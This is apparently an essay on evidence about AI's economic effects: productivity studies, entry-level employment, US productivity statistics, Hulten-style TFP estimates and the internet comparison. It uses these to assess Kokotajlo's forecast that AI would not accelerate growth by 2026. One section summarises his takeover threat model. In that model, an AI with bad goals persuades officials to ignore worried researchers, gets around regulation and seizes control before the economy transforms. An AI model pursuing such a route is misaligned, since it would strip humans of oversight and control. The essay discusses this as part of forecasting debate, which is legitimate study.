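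The survey defined productivity as sales per employee. A firm that passes its savings on to customers as lower prices may show no gain on this measure, even if each worker produces more. The three-year period also began when few firms were using AI. The executives' answers are good evidence about 2023 to 2025 but weak evidence about the coding agents that spread during 2026.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. Statistics Denmark then linked their answers to official records of each worker's pay and hours up to December 2024.

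Earnings and hours changed by almost the same amount for workers who used chatbots as for similar workers who did not. The study rules out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result held even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time. Use was widespread by then. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and offered training, 93% of workers had tried one and 28% used one daily.

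The Danish study did not measure how chatbots affected output, because the researchers had no company accounts after 2022. The records they used would not change if a worker did more in the same hours for the same pay. In the 2025 version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that users saved about 3% of their time on average and that little of this gain reached their wages. Both versions cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so they can't show how AI agents affect pay or hours.

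### Why the gains shrink

Most jobs include a lot of work that AI doesn't speed up. The overall saving depends on how much of the job AI affects:

share of total time saved = share of time spent on AI-assisted tasks × share of that time saved

If a developer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI halves that time, the developer saves 20% of the week. They could produce at most 25% more, since the same work now takes 80% of the time. Even if writing code took no time, output could rise by at most 67%, unless AI also sped up the meetings, testing and planning that fill the other 60% of the week.

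The rest of the work can also grow, because more code requires more review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. Pull requests written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval.

Demirer and colleagues measured this kind of bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. At zero, extra code is worthless without extra human work to go with it. They estimated a value of 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of their model, with one stage of production and equal weight on code and human effort, shows what this means:

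output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Multiplying code by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output by only 24%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by 26%. If human effort also doubles, output rises to nearly 2.3. The actual model has several stages, and the gain shrinks further at each one.

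AI can relieve the bottleneck if it takes over the later stages too. The company in the study by He and colleagues moved much of its reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68% and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. This kept the work moving, but nobody yet knows whether it let through problems that will take years to appear.

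The evidence suggests that longer breaks are a smaller part of the explanation. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other job tasks. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 workers, where AI led people to produce more instead of giving them less to do. The researchers warned of burnout. It is probably more important that the extra tasks, like the quick dashboard in METR's example, can be less valuable than the ones people were already doing.

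Demand also limits the gains. People have only so much time for new apps, and doubling the number of features in a product rarely doubles its sales. The executives in the four-country survey seem to expect this limit too. They predicted that AI would raise their firms' output by 0.8% over three years and reduce employment by 0.7%, which means about half of the productivity gain would go to producing more and half to employing fewer people.

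Some of these limits should weaken as models improve and firms reorganise, and the company in the study by He and colleagues needed most of a year to double its output. But better AI cannot fix weak demand for a firm's products. Software is also probably the industry where AI has advanced furthest, so the large gains in code are a poor guide to what most other firms can expect soon.

### Jobs and young workers

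Any job losses so far appear mainly among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to employment in less exposed occupations, while experienced workers' employment had held steady. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of helping people do them.

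Stanford's Digital Economy Lab published a revised version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* on 12 August 2026. The entry-level employment gap had grown to about 19%, according to Quasa's *AI's 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026). But the study found no widespread job losses and did not claim that AI had caused the gap.

The 19% gap is also relative, so it can include job growth in less exposed occupations as well as job losses in exposed ones. If youth employment started at 100 in both groups and grew to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap would put it at about 89 in the exposed ones, a fall of 11% rather than 19%.

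The main dispute is over whether AI caused the gap. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom could also have hurt young programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded technology firms and when they allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales. These results make both explanations less likely, but they don't rule out that other differences between the occupations caused the gap.

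Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danish workers in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. If AI were replacing beginners directly, the losses should be larger at firms that use it. Employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, which would cause a decline at firms with and without chatbots. The Danish data also end in 2024, before most firms had AI agents that could do a beginner's work.

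More recent French evidence is closer to the Danish result. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 had fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with many of the tasks. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily was not significantly different from that at other firms. This looks more like fewer people changing jobs than AI pushing many of them out.

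*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives. Large American companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest growth. Routine clerical jobs were shrinking and demand for skilled technical staff was growing, but the survey found little sign of a fall in total employment in the near term.

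In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

If the 3% figure holds for the whole American workforce, about five million people have lost a job to AI. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people a month, or more than 70 million over the same period, so AI would account for about 7% of the total. That fits Kokotajlo's picture of real but historically ordinary job losses. But 3% of the sample is fewer than 40 people, and few of them can be sure why their employer let them go. A survey about lost jobs also can't count young people who were never hired.

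## Why national productivity moves slowly, and the comparison with the internet

If many firms were producing more with AI, national labour productivity (output per hour worked) should eventually grow faster. In the United States, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026. That rate would raise output per hour by 61% in ten years, but it is unlikely to last. Growth fell from 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.8% in the fourth.

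### The US pickup began before ChatGPT

| US labour productivity | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized quarterly rate | Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% (first estimate 3.6%) |
| Change from a year earlier | Third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% (first estimate 2.1%) |
| Annual average | 2025 | 2.1% |
| Average yearly rate | End of 2019 to end of 2025 | 2.2% |
| Average yearly rate | 2010s | 1.1% |

These figures cover businesses outside farming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) raised its third-quarter estimate on 8 December, after a large upward revision to GDP, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). A month earlier, the BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* had given the lower figure for the year. If productivity rose 2.4% over the year and at a 4.9% rate in the last quarter, it grew at only about a 1.6% rate in the other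 three.

Averages over several years are more reliable, and they show a pickup. But half of the period since 2019 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Part of the pickup also comes from better data on hours worked. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left output unchanged, which helped raise the average since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

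Europe has not had a similar pickup. The European Central Bank calculated that output per hour rose 0.9% in the euro area between the end of 2019 and mid-2024, compared with 6.7% in the United States. Britain did little better than the euro area. European and American firms can buy the same AI models, so access to AI can't explain the gap, although American firms may have used them more.

Labour productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment. Economists use total factor productivity (TFP) to measure the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Ignoring changes in workers' skills:

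labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

Suppose capital earns 40% of national income, capital per hour worked grows by 3%, and labour productivity rises by 2.1%. Investment then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the productivity rise, and total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for the other 0.9. For comparison, the US Congressional Budget Office expects TFP in businesses outside farming to grow by an average of 1.1% a year over the next 30 years.

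*AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026) reports calculations by Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, that higher TFP did not cause the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025, and that TFP fell in 2026. He was speaking in July, before the strong third quarter, and early TFP estimates are rough. Still, a fall would not be surprising during a building boom, because servers count as capital once companies install them, and measured TFP falls if the extra output comes later.

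### Brynjolfsson's case for AI, and the replies

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI was finally raising national productivity. He estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's 1.4% average, according to The Decoder. New data had just lowered the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, as Fortune (2026) reported, while output seemed to be growing quickly.

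Later data weakened this case. Brynjolfsson cited GDP growth of 3.7% for the fourth quarter of 2025, in a passage that appears in Carrigan's *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying*. That figure was apparently a running estimate, and official data now show growth of 0.2%. Productivity grew 2.1% in 2025 on an annual average, or 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the same quarter of 2025, according to BLS figures reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. The downward revision of 403,000 jobs is also small next to total US payrolls of about 160 million, and on its own would add about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth.

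Even if the 2.7% figure had been correct, its cause would still be uncertain. Some of the growth in output may have come from building data centres. Economists told Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that hiring has also been weak and the labour force has grown slowly. A firm that sells more without hiring may be using AI, or it may be getting more work out of its existing staff. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms.

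Four economists at the Federal Reserve Board reached a similar conclusion with later data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They judged that AI had had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predate generative AI, but they expect large and lasting effects eventually. Most of their analysis was completed in June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

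In July, Jason Furman made a rough estimate, also reported by 冯, that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He estimated that productivity grew by 2.1% a year over that time, or about 14% overall, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the growth. If the whole half-point came after the start of 2024, it would be about 0.2 points a year. That seems the most reasonable guess for now, since it fits both the modest use of AI that firms report and the large gains of a few heavy users.

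Brynjolfsson bet Robert Gordon, an economist known for doubting that new technology will revive growth, that US productivity would grow by an average of at least 1.8% a year through the 2020s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Growth averaged 2.2% over the first six years, so about 1.2% a year for the rest of the decade would be enough for him to win. But the bet is only on the growth rate, so winning wouldn't prove that AI caused the growth.

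### Hulten's theorem and the size of the gain

Even a large saving on one kind of work may make little difference to the whole economy. A result by the economist Charles Hulten gives a simple way to estimate the effect:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP affected × average cost saving

If accounting work makes up 2% of GDP and AI makes it 30% cheaper, the economy can produce everything it did before with 0.6% fewer resources (0.02 × 0.30). It can use the resources it saves to make other things, so TFP rises by about 0.6%.

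Hulten's theorem assumes that prices reflect the real cost of resources and that changes are small. If AI made accounting almost free, accounting would shrink to a tiny share of GDP, and lowering its cost further would add almost nothing. Growth would then depend on the work that AI had not made cheaper. The formula would overstate the gain in this case, but it understates the gain if people buy much more of a service when its price falls.

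Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, applied this reasoning to AI in 2024. He estimated that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of GDP over ten years, that using it would be profitable for 23% of those tasks, and that it would cut their labour costs by 27%. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value produced in the affected work, which gives:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.66%

That is a total for ten years, so the yearly gain is about 0.07 percentage points. The 27% is roughly the average saving in early experiments with professional writing and customer support. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision.

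Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large. The table shows their inputs and those in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute. The comparison is from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
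|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Years covered | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| TFP gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

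Korinek and colleagues express cost savings as logarithms, so 0.30 means 26% cheaper, 0.45 means 36% cheaper and 0.80 means 55% cheaper.

The biggest reason for the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's is how much work they think AI can affect. If Acemoglu had used 60% for that input and changed nothing else, his ten-year gain would have been about 2%. Using their 40% cost saving instead would have raised it only to about 1%. Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy in which firms actually use AI, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. That difference accounts for a factor of 6.5 of the tenfold gap. They disagree much less about how much AI helps once a firm uses it.

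Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario also has firms using AI for 30% of the economy's work, but with much larger savings. GDP rises by more than TFP in their scenarios, partly because more productive firms invest more. By 2030, GDP is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% larger than it would be without AI, depending on the scenario, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Published forecasts vary even more. Cunningham (2025) lists estimates of AI's effect on yearly growth that range from Acemoglu's 0.07% to 18%, the latter from a scenario in which AI eventually automates nearly all work.

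Data on AI use suggest that Acemoglu's estimate of the ten-year gain is too low. Executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for 1.5 hours a week. If AI reduces the time for a task by 27%, that work would have taken about 2.05 hours without it, so they saved 0.55 hours, or 1.4% of a 40-hour week. If all workers saved that much, TFP would rise by about 0.7% after multiplying the saving by labour's share. Acemoglu's entire ten-year gain would then have come in the first three years after ChatGPT's release.

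Executives are not typical workers, however, and time saved doesn't always become output. A gain of 0.7% over three years is less than a quarter of a percentage point a year, which ordinary revisions to the productivity data could hide. The formula also excludes new products and faster scientific research, which may eventually matter more than doing existing tasks at lower cost.

### The productivity J-curve and free services

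Firms often have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. They train staff, clean up data, redesign jobs and abandon projects that don't work. This work is a form of investment, but national accounts miss most of it. They count the hours spent on it as labour but don't count the improved organisation it creates as output. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then rises.

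Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. One year, five of them stop making products and redesign the business around AI, so output falls to 95 and measured productivity falls by 5%. The next year, all 100 return to production and make 108 units. Productivity is now 8% higher than at the start, but the statistics show a fall followed by a jump of nearly 14%.

Furman thinks firms in 2026 are at different points on this curve. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but haven't benefited yet. Most have hardly started. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and made large gains. He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year as more firms learn, but not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

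The J-curve is plausible but hard to test, because both weak and strong productivity growth can fit it. Slok said AI might be following such a curve, then added, "Maybe not." To hide half a percentage point of US growth in one year, firms would have to increase their uncounted investment by about $155 billion from the previous year, which is more than the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026. An increase that large is possible, since reorganising a firm can cost much more than the software, but nobody has measured it.

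GDP also leaves out most of the value of free services. When someone uses a free chatbot instead of paying for a tutor or translator, GDP can even fall. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion in value from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid for it, or about 0.3% of US GDP. They based the estimate on how much people said they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. Only the yearly increase in this value would add to growth, so counting it in GDP would not turn slow growth into a boom. Kokotajlo's forecast was also about GDP, not how much people benefit.

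### What the internet did to growth

Kokotajlo supported his 2026 claim mainly by arguing that the internet had not accelerated world GDP growth either. Whether that is true depends on the country and on how one measures the world economy.

US productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3% between 1995 and 2004, then fell back to about 1.5%. Economists attribute much of the rise to information technology, of which the internet was only one part. Chips and computers were improving very quickly, and firms, especially in retail and wholesale trade, learned to use them. Investment in telecommunications and computers also boomed, much like investment in data centres now.

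World growth changed less, averaging about 3% a year at market exchange rates in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s. With the IMF's purchasing-power weights, it rose from a little over 3% in the 1990s to nearly 4% in the 2000s, even though the 2000s included the financial crisis. Much of that rise came from fast-growing poorer countries. China's economy grew by roughly 10% a year in both decades, while its share of the world economy rose from about 6% to about 10%. That larger share alone added about 0.4 percentage points to world growth, or half of the increase.

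The American productivity surge was simply too small to stand out in world GDP. Productivity growth rose by about 1.5 points in businesses that produce roughly three-quarters of US output, and the United States was about a fifth of the world economy:

1.5 × 0.75 × 0.20 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

This is an upper limit on the internet's direct effect through American productivity, because it includes everything else that raised productivity in those years. It is also about as large as the effect of AI investment on world growth in 2025. Kokotajlo's comparison therefore holds for the world, where any effect was too small to separate from other influences, but not for the United States, where growth accelerated for almost a decade.

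A technology can also contribute to growth without making it faster. US GDP per person grew by about 1.9% a year from 1870 to 2024, and Moneywise reports that the trend stayed steady through electrification, the combustion engine and computers. New technologies may have kept growth going as the gains from older ones ran out, and the internet and AI could do the same.

The internet is also a fairly low standard for AI's effect. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic compares its modest scenario to the internet's economic impact. In that scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030. Kokotajlo expected AI's impact to look like this in 2026, but not for long afterwards.

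### Kokotajlo's argument that takeover could come first

Eight months before the forecast, Kokotajlo (2020) had given fuller reasons in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, arguing that AI could take control from humans before it made the world economy grow noticeably faster. He was objecting to the common practice of judging AI progress by economic growth. Cotra, for example, defined transformative AI by its effect on growth. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, described a "slow takeoff" as one in which world GDP doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so on Christiano's view there should be a long and obvious warning in the growth figures.

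Kokotajlo thought that people worried about AI risk should watch for the "point of no return", when humans lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, rather than for faster economic growth. Advances in AI would cause both, but they might depend on different AI abilities, and each would follow those abilities after its own delay. He therefore saw no strong reason to expect them at the same time.

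He gave several reasons why loss of control might come first. Speeding up the whole economy can take years, because it means designing new products, building factories and competing with established firms. AI must also be cheaper than workers to replace many of them, but an AI that costs $1 million a day to run could still be worth using to gain political power. An AI with bad goals might only need to persuade people in authority to keep ignoring a small group of worried researchers. Governments might keep the best systems secret, or regulation might hold back commercial use until AI was powerful enough to get around the rules.

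Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world growth did not speed up much until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on this analogy. One objection is that population and output were already growing unusually fast by 1700, at least in Britain, so the growth figures might have given some warning. He later accepted that the example was weaker support than he had thought.

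Christiano was not persuaded by the main argument either. In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo recounted that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI companies can develop and release products much faster than older industries could. Companies could therefore deploy a new system across the economy in the months or years before a much better one replaced it.

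The commenter Matthew Barnett gave Kokotajlo another reason to expect a delay, quoting a textbook account of how steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly adjustment and could even reduce output at first. Kokotajlo called this "an excellent point" and added a link to a paper by the economists who later developed the J-curve. So he had a mechanism in mind when he wrote the 2021 forecast, though he gave only the internet comparison in the text.

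New AI products have since reached customers as quickly as Christiano expected. Most of Anthropic's revenue, for example, comes from recent models. But national productivity has barely responded, because customers have to make slow changes before they benefit, which supports Kokotajlo's view of delays. Kokotajlo wrote that growth would come "some time after" the necessary abilities. He did not anticipate that spending by investors who expected AI to improve could raise GDP before AI was capable of much. The data-centre boom partly reversed the order he expected, although its effect on world growth has been small.

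The most distinctive part of his argument, that AI would take over before it transformed the economy, is still untested. In the unpublished sequel to his forecast, the takeover happens in 2027. Slow growth up to 2026 shows only that powerful AI products can exist for years without transforming the economy.

### How much credit a forecast of no change deserves

World economic growth had stayed within a narrow range for decades outside crises, so anyone who ignored AI would also have predicted no acceleration by 2026. A correct forecast deserves credit only to the extent that others thought the outcome less likely than the forecaster did.

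Suppose that in 2021 Kokotajlo gave a 95% chance that AI would not accelerate world growth by 2026, while a sceptic gave 99% and a third person gave 50%. These probabilities are invented, because Kokotajlo published none for this claim. If no acceleration comes, the evidence favours Kokotajlo over the third person by almost two to one (0.95 ÷ 0.50) and favours the sceptic over Kokotajlo by a tiny margin (0.99 ÷ 0.95).

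His definition of acceleration was also demanding. In the comments on the 2020 essay, he said he meant growth rising noticeably, "say, to 9%+ per year". World growth in 2026 is about 3.1%, so the forecast would have remained correct by that definition even if AI had doubled the growth rate.

In 2020, Kokotajlo wrote that various people had told him that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 implied close to a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025. The IMF puts 2025 world growth at 3.5%. Kokotajlo deserves credit for rejecting that reasoning at the time, because his belief that transformative AI was close would otherwise have led him to a badly wrong growth forecast.

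There seem to have been few such people, though. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, found that the median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year in all five groups surveyed, including AI company employees. Respondents expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but even the people building the technology expected growth only modestly above the standard forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

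Kokotajlo's growth forecast is more impressive alongside his other predictions. He expected useful AI assistants, hundreds of millions of users and heavy investment, but no acceleration in economic growth. A forecaster who foresaw only the first three could easily have expected much faster growth. But an economist who saw AI as an ordinary technology, useful but slow to spread, would have accepted the same combination.

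The two views differ much more about what comes next. In an example in his 2020 essay, Kokotajlo imagined world growth going from 3% to 300% a year "without stopping at 30%". In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, the US economy grows at about twice its normal rate by 2030. The quiet years up to 2026 are evidence for Kokotajlo's view, but several years of steady 4% or 5% US growth, with humans still in control, would be stronger evidence against it.
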